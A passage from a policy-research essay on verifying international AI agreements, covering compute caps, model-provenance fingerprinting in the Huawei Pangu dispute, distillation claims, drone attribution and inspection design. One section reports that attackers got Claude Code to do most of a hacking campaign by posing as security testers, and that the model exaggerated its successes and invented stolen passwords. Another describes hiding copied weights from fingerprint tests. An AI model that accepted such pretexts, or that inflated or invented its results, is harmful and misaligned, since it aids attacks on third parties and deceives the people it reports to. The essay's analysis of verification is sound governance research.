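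Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this problem is already close. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that whether it was depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest may have used more. He guessed that one of these, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient. If so, building an equivalent model now would still take about 10^26 operations. That reasoning is sound, but both of its inputs are guesses, and another year of similar progress would put the model well below the limit.

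Governments would also have to decide which computing counts towards a cap. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the compute used to train a model. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. A cap on pretraining alone would not limit either use, and Kaplan warns that such a cap could push companies to do more of both.

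The draft treaty on superintelligence, the strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, sets very low limits to address these problems. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, limit further training of an existing model to 10^23, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites could not find a group that small, so inspectors would have to register almost every AI chip at the start and track it from then on.

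## Disputed models and AI incidents: whose system was it?

Once a model is public or has caused damage, investigators must still establish who made it and who used it, even though they no longer have to look for a hidden building. No AI agreement has led to such an investigation yet, but companies and governments have already argued over these questions in disputes about copying, hacking and military drones.

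### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. It claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model, which has 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had copied Qwen's weights into a larger model and continued training that model. Whether one model was built from another would also matter under an agreement that required companies to register new models or held them responsible for what others built from their weights.

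Yoon and colleagues derived their fingerprint from a model's attention layers, which determine how strongly each word affects the interpretation of the others. Each layer has four large tables of weights. The group calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. This gave them four curves per model, each showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. To compare two models, they rescaled the curves so that only the shapes mattered, stretched the shorter curves if one model had fewer layers, and calculated the correlation between the shapes, where 1 is a perfect match.

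The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen, and found very similar curves.

Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that the lab said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked any open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though copies survived.

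According to zhangxinyue (2025), the accusers had also found a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team. This is weak evidence that Huawei copied the model's weights, because open-source licences commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices, and a company can reuse the code that runs a model without copying its weights.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, but unrelated models can look alike too. Yoon and colleagues did not give a rate of false matches, the same gap that weakened the FBI's anthrax comparison. They found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family and attributed them to shared training methods, so 0.927 may be only slightly more than similar methods can produce. They also assume that the spread changes smoothly from layer to layer, and smooth curves are more likely than jagged ones to match by chance.

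Later experiments give the objection some support. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied the HonestAGI test to independently trained models and to models of different sizes from the same series, and found that the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) trained four small models, using two datasets and two random starting points. Models trained on the same data from different starting points developed similar patterns in their attention weights, although none had been copied from another. Huawei and Alibaba may well have trained on much of the same public text.

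However, Zhang and Goldstein also ran the HonestAGI test on a standard benchmark, where it identified 99.2% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. Both results can be correct if the benchmark's unrelated models differ more from one another than those Chen and colleagues chose. Nobody has established which comparison is closer to the Pangu case.

The analysis therefore gave good grounds for suspecting copying but did not prove it. It certainly did not justify the group's further claim that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct. Huawei could have largely settled the matter by releasing versions of Pangu saved early in training. A model trained from scratch starts as random numbers, so it would at first have had none of Qwen's structure.

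### How often the tests are wrong

Model weights have a great advantage over soil or blood as evidence because every laboratory can have an identical copy and testing does not use them up. Both models in the Pangu dispute were public, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) complain in *modelDNA* that no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

The tool is meant to make such checks routine. It downloads a small sample of a model's weights, compares it with 37 well-known models, and gives no verdict if the evidence is unclear. Its developers regard a false accusation as the worst possible error. In a trial on real models, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 cases and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs.

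That is a good result, but the trial was small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%. At that rate, an investigator who compared one unrelated model with all 37 in the collection should expect about one false match.

Other tests do well or badly depending on who chose the models. The table gives the share of related pairs that each test identified when its threshold allowed 1% of unrelated pairs to match. The first column of results comes from Zhang and Goldstein, and the second from *Spanner* (2026), which used 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs that the developers of a test called AWM had assembled.

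| Test | Zhang and Goldstein | *Spanner* |
|---|---|---|
| HonestAGI's test | 99.2% | not tested |
| Zhang and Goldstein's test (MDIR) | 100% | not tested |
| AWM | not tested | 100% |
| Spanner | not tested | 96.7% |
| HuRef | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' test (Trace) | not tested | 66.7% |
| REEF | 63.4% | 30% |

REEF caught less than half as many related pairs on the second set as on the first. AWM's developers chose the pairs on which it got a perfect score. With only 90 unrelated pairs, a single false match would be more than 1% of them, so the second column shows what each test caught while making no false matches.

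Zhang and Goldstein's method comes closer to measuring how likely a coincidence is. It looks for a hidden alignment between two models' tables of word representations and calculates the probability of an alignment that good if the models were unrelated. In one experiment, they gave a Qwen model a new vocabulary and retrained it. The test found nothing after 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, but after 3.3 billion, that probability was 10^-4750.

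A number that small rules out luck, but two models that started from the same random numbers would also match, even if neither developer had seen the other's finished model. The method is also poor at determining how models descend from one another, so investigators would need release dates or training records to show who copied whom. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin" and do not accuse Huawei.

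A determined copier can make a copied model harder to identify by rearranging its weights, which can be done without changing its behaviour. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that this defeats three of the four signals their tool uses. Adding random noise works less well. Zhang and Goldstein found that the match with the original was still plain after they added enough noise to reduce a model almost to guessing on a standard exam. A less familiar risk is that the accuser is dishonest. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, warn that some existing tests are vulnerable to "false claim attacks", in which somebody makes a model that isn't a copy look like one.

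All these methods require the weights. If a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders have to judge it by its answers, and error rates are much higher. *CertClaim* (2026) reports how well several methods could tell whether a coding service was running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Two of them wrongly flagged none of 36 honest services but missed about one substitution in seven. A third caught every substitution but wrongly flagged four of the 36. The worst wrongly flagged 20 of 30 honest services.

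An owner can prepare for a dispute by training a model to give odd answers to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on six marked models and 14 unmarked ones, and found that as few as ten questions gave a good balance between missed copies and false matches. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) described a different method, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's answers on certain subjects, and reported no abnormal false positives.

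In 2024 a mark of this kind helped, by accident, to show that the makers of a supposedly separate model, Llama3-V, had substantially copied a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models could read rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones. Marks protect owners who want others to recognise their model, but a developer hiding a forbidden model would have no reason to plant one.

### Distillation and the seller's logs

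The weight tests cannot detect distillation, because training a model on another model's outputs does not copy that model's weights. The best evidence is usually in the records of the company whose model produced the outputs.

In February 2026 two American companies made accusations based on such records. OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions by using third-party services that concealed the source of their requests. Later that month Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China, accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

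Anthropic described its evidence in general terms. It had matched internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and other companies had seen some of the same activity. Groups of accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

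This account is plausible, and the details about staff profiles are particularly damaging if accurate. But Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check how it assigned accounts to laboratories. This matters because Anthropic said that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. The company also competes with the laboratories it accused, and it cited the campaigns to argue for American controls on chip exports.

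Even with complete logs, investigators could show only that a laboratory had collected the answers. They would need its training data to show that it had trained a model on them. DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges is too small to have trained a model from scratch, but it would be almost a fifth of the about 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model.

The three laboratories did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, in material published with a paper in Nature. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the pretraining data for the model underlying R1, but that some of the web pages it used contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. That could explain why a model sounds like ChatGPT, but it would not explain thousands of coordinated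 accounts.

A White House memo by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Anthropic had used the same phrase in February. If the memo relied on the companies' logs, it does not independently confirm their evidence.

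### A hacking campaign that one company could see

Anthropic had made a more serious attribution in November 2025. It reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. It had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It said Claude had done 80–90% of the work, with people making decisions at only a few points. The hackers had got Claude to do this by claiming that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the activity in September, banned the accounts, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

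The report's claim that the hackers used Claude is much stronger than its 80–90% figure. Anthropic was in the best position to know whether Claude was used, since it had the prompts and the model's replies, and the admission was embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety. The figure deserves more caution because the admission was also good publicity for what Claude could do. Anthropic also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its successes to the hackers or invented stolen passwords.

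The second claim, that a state was behind the group, depends on evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Security companies that attribute an attack usually release technical traces such as the attackers' internet addresses and samples of their software, which other defenders can look for on their own networks. Anthropic released none, and several security researchers criticised it for this. It did not name the victims either. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China opposes hacking.

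Anthropic had some good reasons not to publish the logs, which could have exposed the victims and taught other hackers how to avoid detection. But without the logs, outsiders could not check even simple claims against the records. The company first announced that the hackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Either the company found the error itself or somebody noticed that the number was implausible.

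The Salisbury suspects were easier for outsiders to investigate because journalists could search Russian databases that had leaked years before the poisoning. With an AI model, only the company holds the logs, and it has its own interests. If hackers downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own computers, the company would have no logs of the attack. Investigators would then have only the traces left on the victims' networks, and these may not show which model the hackers used or whether they used one.

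### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A case from Libya shows how little a drone's wreckage can reveal about who chose a target. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on the country reported on fighting a year earlier. Forces allied with the UN-recognised government in Tripoli had driven back those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers and supply convoys.

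The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. According to the panel, such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news outlets concluded that a robot had hunted people on its own for the first time, and some reported that it had killed someone.

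The panel had not established either claim. Its photographs of a Kargu-2's remains were good evidence that the weapon had reached Libya in breach of the embargo, but it did not describe a particular attack in which the drone selected its own target, or identify anyone the drone had killed. The panel described how the weapons were programmed without explaining how it knew. It also said they had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean that an operator was in control. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and its earlier marketing had advertised the drone's autonomy.

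Wreckage rarely resolves this kind of dispute, because the same drone can often fly with or without an operator in control, and the difference may be a software setting. An explosion can destroy the memory that recorded the setting, and the most useful records may be on a control station that the attackers still hold. At Kafr Zeita, engineers could work out from a bent cylinder how fast it had hit the ground, but damage to a drone doesn't show whether a person or the software selected its target.

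Radio recordings could help investigators, but they can also mislead them. Even if a drone lost contact with its operator before striking, the operator might already have marked the target on a screen. An investigator would need the drone's stored data or the operator's records, and preferably both, to tell whether the operator or the drone selected the target.

The panel was enforcing an arms embargo, so it did not need to settle the point. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. Under a rule that required a person to approve each target, the case would depend entirely on the missing evidence.

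### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss such rules. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks.

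Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced plans to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which described the Chinese statement as light on details. The announcement appears weaker than the original proposal because a channel allows governments to notify each other of incidents but doesn't require them to. Neither account of the talks includes a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or a way to investigate if one side suspects the other of failing to report.

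President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had said the same about decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is potentially much broader.

It is unclear how much broader the agreement is, because Bessent described it in three different ways, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone strike. The last might allow a commander to approve an offensive and leave every target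 to software. Under that version, a Kargu-2 that chose its own victims could comply as long as a soldier had launched it.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. In the published account, Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" but no inspections or required records. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence or ask the other. When the United States asked Moscow about Sverdlovsk in 1980, it received a false answer within days and had no means of checking it.

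## Which investigative methods an AI agreement could use

The table compares eleven weapons investigations. Times run from the event to the first finding about who was responsible, or to the investigators' report if they could not name anyone. The times start from Iran's complaint for the Iran–Iraq war, and from the start of the UN's mandate for Iraq's weapons programmes.

| Case | Access | Main evidence | Standard of proof | Power to name a culprit | Time to a finding | Consequence |
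|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None for 13 years | Map of victims, wind records, autopsies | Scientific judgement | Yes, as private scientists | 15 years | None |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Refugees across the border | Interviews, leaves, blood | None stated | US accused; UN experts could not tell | Never settled | None |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1983–88 | Iran, rarely Iraq | Bombs, patients | Experts' unanimous view | Not asked in 1984; named Iraq in 1986 | 28 months | Condemnation, no penalty |
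| Iraq's programmes, 1991 | Any site | Purchase records | Iraq had to prove its account | Suspect already known | 4 years | Sanctions continued; invasion in 2003 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Full police powers | Mutations in spores, work records | Beyond reasonable doubt, never tested | Yes | Nearly 7 years | Suspect died before any charge |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Seven and a half hours | Blood, soil, rockets | Clear and convincing | No | 26 days | Syria joined the convention under threat of air strikes |
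| Kafr Zeita, 2016 | The cylinder, never the site | Corrosion, impact damage | Reasonable grounds | Yes, from 2019 | Over 9 years | Files for future trials |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | An airbase, never the town | Crater, sarin impurities | "Sufficient" evidence | Yes | Under 7 months | Russia ended the mandate |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Full for Britain | Camera footage, travel records | "Highly likely" at first | Britain yes, OPCW no | 8 days | Diplomats expelled, no trial |
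| Douma, 2018 | Early visits, later refused | Cylinders, traces of chlorine | Reasonable grounds | Yes, from 2019 | Nearly 5 years | Syria had already lost its OPCW rights |
| Illinka, 2024 | Full for Ukraine | Grenade, video | None stated | Ukraine yes, OPCW no | 26 months | One colonel named as a suspect |

Investigators who reached the scene early could usually establish quickly what had happened. The main exception is Khan Shaykhun, where investigators never visited the town but had samples from the victims and from Syria's own stock. Even with access, identifying who was responsible could be slow. The FBI could search any American laboratory, but it still took nearly seven years.

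The strength of the evidence had little effect on the consequences for the accused state. UN experts repeatedly found that Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers, but Iraq faced no penalty. Gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons later helped to justify an invasion, although they did not show that it still had any. Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons before the UN had reported on the Ghouta attack.

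UN and OPCW investigators have blamed Iraq, Syria and Islamic State, but never a permanent member of the Security Council, even when Britain and Ukraine accused Russia. The United States and China, both permanent members, lead in AI, so an AI inspectorate would have to be prepared to blame a permanent member, which these bodies have not yet done.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

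Arms inspectors usually have something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. The paper argues that there is no comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous. That is right about dangerous capabilities, but a limit on compute is easier to check because chips and electricity are physical.

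Copied model weights are much harder to trace than a missile. The copy is identical to the original, which the owner still has, and copying leaves no physical evidence like the bent cylinder from Kafr Zeita. Investigators would depend on records of who opened or transferred the files, and the suspect usually holds those records. They might be nearly all the evidence in an AI case, whereas Syria's flight logs were one piece of evidence among many at Khan Shaykhun.

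Inspectors could also learn commercial secrets. A company may worry more about a competitor than about a foreign army, and an inspector who has seen its training methods could later work for that competitor.

An AI agreement would also need faster investigations. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, while AI capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, after the 26 months that Ukraine's investigation took, a developer could repeat a forbidden run with about a fiftieth of the compute. A finding after nine years would be useful only to historians and perhaps prosecutors.

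### A trigger that any member can pull

An AI agreement could use this method unchanged. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which no permanent member of the Security Council can veto, is a good model.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes a riskier approach. Its Executive Council would approve challenge inspections, and all the council's "proactive" decisions would need consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, any council member could block an inspection of itself.

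The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the opposite rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes 31 of 41 votes, so it goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it. An AI agreement would do better to copy this rule.

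Making investigations easy to trigger also makes false accusations easier, as Russia's complaints about laboratories in Ukraine showed. Requiring the accuser to submit some evidence would help, as would publishing the result when investigators find nothing.

### Why nobody has used a challenge inspection

The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes challenge inspections as one of the convention's "most innovative features". Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. But no state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

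Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains how a challenge inspection works. The accusing state identifies the site and the reason for its suspicion. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It then has 24 hours to propose a different boundary for the inspection. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the proposed boundary, the accused state's proposal is used. A state that used every stage could gain four and a half days and still choose the boundary. It could also remove sensitive papers and equipment.

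A state that suspects another of a violation has several reasons not to request an inspection, one of which is that it must reveal some of what it knows. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, but it never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, suspected that the US did not want to expose its intelligence.

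The inspectors might also find nothing, and a guilty government would then claim that they had cleared it. Or the government might refuse to let them in. That would break the convention, but the accuser would still have to persuade other states to act.

States could also request inspections in retaliation. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a request jointly, and he expects the Council to reject a retaliatory one as frivolous. That seems optimistic, because the same rule makes both honest and malicious requests hard to block. A retaliatory inspection would go ahead if 11 of the Council's 41 members did not vote to block it. When the Council voted on funding for attribution in October 2018, 14 members did not support it.

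Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused because states do not request them when a great power backs the violator. Russia could not have blocked a request to inspect Syria on its own, but it could have protected Syria from the consequences of refusing, which would have made the request look pointless.

States also had options other than requesting an inspection. In April 2018 the United States fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that if the United States knew enough to bomb the site, it knew enough to request an inspection. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice under a separate arrangement and found nothing suspicious, but Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit.

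Busch and Pilat complained in a book that the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, were not using all their tools. A reviewer for NDU Press (2018) objected that the two organisations cannot go further than their members want. The reviewer has the better argument on challenge inspections, since only a member state can request one.

An AI agreement could adapt challenge inspections for use at data centres. They are unsuitable for finding copied weights, because someone could carry these out of the building on a drive long before the inspectors arrived.

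The most important change would be to make inspections routine, with sites chosen at random. An inspection would then no longer imply an accusation, and a state with secret intelligence could wait for the next one without revealing what it knows. The inspectorate should also be able to start an inspection itself. The operator should have to preserve all its logs from the moment it receives notice, because four and a half days is enough time to delete them.

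*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine only a few randomly chosen chips or racks to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Visits could also be more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technical checks that are not ready yet.

### Twenty false alarms for every two violators

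Because states are reluctant to accuse each other, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to request one. But an automatic system would also flag innocent sites.

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, two of which are violating the agreement. A test detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites. On average, it would flag 1.8 violators and about 20 compliant sites, so only about 8% of the flagged sites would be violators.

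This result occurs because there are 499 innocent sites for every violator. It surprises many people because a test that is wrong about only 2% of innocent sites sounds reliable. Even if everyone complied, the test would raise about 20 false alarms each time inspectors ran it, or about 240 a year if they ran it monthly.

If inspectors gave every flagged site a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would on average flag 1.62 of the 1.8 violators again, but only 0.4 of the 20 innocent sites. About 80% of the sites flagged twice would be violators.

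The second test also reduces the chance of catching each violator from 90% to 81%, because a violator must fail both tests before anyone accuses it. The chance that at least one of the two violators escapes is then about 34%.

The gain also depends on the tests being independent. Electricity records and satellite images of cooling equipment are not independent, because both indicate how much power a site uses, so a cryptocurrency mine could trigger both. If the second test also flagged half the innocent sites flagged by the first, only about 14% of the remaining alarms would be real. A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as private interviews with staff.

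An alarm should therefore lead to a quiet second check before anyone makes an accusation, especially in public.

### Experts and laboratories

An AI agreement could use a standing roster of experts, with some changes. Many experts on the UN's roster have never worked together. An AI investigation would have to produce results in weeks, so it would need a permanent core team that already knew the hardware and had practised together. Outside experts could help with unusual cases.

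Recruiting that team would be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people.

Keeping inspectors independent is a further problem. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists conditions for trustworthy fact-finding, including that OPCW staff must not take instructions from any government or other outside source. AI inspectors would also need rules on owning shares in AI companies and a waiting period before joining one. Both restrictions would make the jobs even harder to fill.

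An AI agreement could already use accredited laboratories and blind tests, at least for models whose weights are public. Much as the OPCW uses control samples, an AI inspectorate could send laboratories pairs of models and ask which pairs are related, with only the inspectorate knowing the answer. This would help with a weakness in current provenance tests, whose results vary depending on who chose the models.

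The tests would need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that its false-match rate was below 2%, a laboratory would have to examine about 150 unrelated pairs without a false match. The inspectorate could test its inspectors in the same way, by hiding false entries in a practice site's records.

Investigators can split logs as the OPCW splits its samples, giving identical copies to the accused, the inspectorate and a third party. They can also publish a hash of each log, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can prove that nobody has edited a log since the investigators sealed it, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. Operators would therefore have to submit hashes continuously, before they knew which records anyone would check.

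Splitting samples among laboratories is unsuitable for secret model weights because a leaked copy could spread around the world, whereas losing a soil sample does little harm. Inspectors should test secret weights at the company's own site, on equipment that both sides trust.

### Facts, decisions and trials

One body should establish the facts and another should decide the consequences, and an AI agreement could use this arrangement with little change. Trapp, who advised the convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, describes how inspectors turn a legal question into technical ones. For AI, "Did this company break the limit?" would become "How many chips ran, for how long and at what speed?" Governments would then decide how to respond.

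Trapp found that the Chemical Weapons Convention is vague about who determines whether a state has complied. Some negotiators expected each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council of the OPCW to decide. An AI agreement should state who decides, and that body should vote without vetoes, as the Executive Council does.

Under an AI agreement, the same investigators should both confirm a violation and identify who committed it. Splitting these tasks in Syria added years to the Kafr Zeita investigation.

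An AI agreement would also need different standards of proof for different decisions. A large training run might finish within a month, so reasonable suspicion could be enough for a short pause, but a penalty should require much stronger evidence. Even a pause would be expensive for an innocent company, which is another reason to require a second test before any pause.

An AI agreement could adapt the practice of keeping evidence for later trials. Companies may delete old logs for ordinary reasons, so the duty to keep them would have to apply before anyone suspected a violation. The agreement would also have to require each country to make violations a crime, and someone would have to check that each country had done so, since Syria neglected the same duty for years. Trials could still punish the people responsible even if a finding came too late to stop the project.

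### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a summit in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July he proposed a global body that could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", which would include OpenAI, and again cited the IAEA as one of several models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

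Researchers have offered more detailed plans. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an international AI agency that the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and set up by 2028. That would be fast, given that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That paper recommends starting with trial inspections of data centres.

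Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that agreements between two countries almost always rely on the parties to inspect each other. Agreements among many countries use an international organisation's inspectors about ten times as often. Their AI inspectorate would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people to investigate anomalies. This part of the design comes from the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, whose system has 337 facilities.

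The main argument against international inspection bodies is that they fail against powerful states. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes three cases. IAEA inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work and international pressure led to a deal, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. The OPCW found Syria responsible for chemical attacks, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not open an official investigation.

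Inspectors established the facts in Iran and Syria, but enforcement failed. That failure is less serious than it first appears, because governments can impose their own penalties once they have a credible finding. The Ukrainian case is more worrying for an AI agreement because the accused was a great power and no international body tried to name the culprit.

Other critics doubt that governments would create a strong inspectorate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, notes that the bombing of Hiroshima produced a common view of the nuclear danger, and that no common view of the danger from AI exists yet. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s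 and none in the following decade.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing states could make an agreement on autonomous weapons without the great powers, as 111 countries did when they signed the treaty banning cluster munitions. This could at least make using autonomous weapons more embarrassing. The same approach would do little to limit training runs, since the largest AI companies are in the United States and China.

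Those two countries might do better to inspect each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks leaving the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each country could judge the evidence itself and respond without a council's permission. But this method also depends on both sides wanting it to continue. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

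If governments create an international body, they will have to give the leading AI countries a reason to join without letting them block investigations. The IAEA offers a partial solution. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency's 35-member board has 13 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI inspectorate could likewise guarantee seats to the United States and China but give neither a veto.

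### Who pays the investigators

A powerful state can also weaken an inspectorate by withholding funding. In July 2026 the American envoy to Syria congratulated the country on regaining its rights at the OPCW (Alsaidi 2026, *Barrack congratulates Syria on restoring rights and privileges at OPCW*). By October the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The State Department itself had described the affected agencies as directly advancing American security (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

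By late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the organisation's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to pause operations in December. Work on destroying banned munitions in Syria might also have to stop, months after inspectors found undeclared weapons there.

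The funding shortfall threatens the OPCW's work even though it is not a response to any finding and the United States had supported the OPCW's power to name perpetrators. No other member can overrule a government that doesn't pay.

An AI inspectorate would cost more to staff than the OPCW. Hiring 100 senior engineers at $500,000 each would take $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's entire budget. The draft treaty on superintelligence would collect the money from the members of its Executive Council, who would probably include the countries most in need of inspection.

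A fee on AI chip sales would spread the cost more widely but would make the inspectorate depend on the industry it inspects. A simpler option would be a reserve fund large enough for two years of work, so that investigators who reported a violation by their largest contributor would not soon have to ask it for the next year's money.
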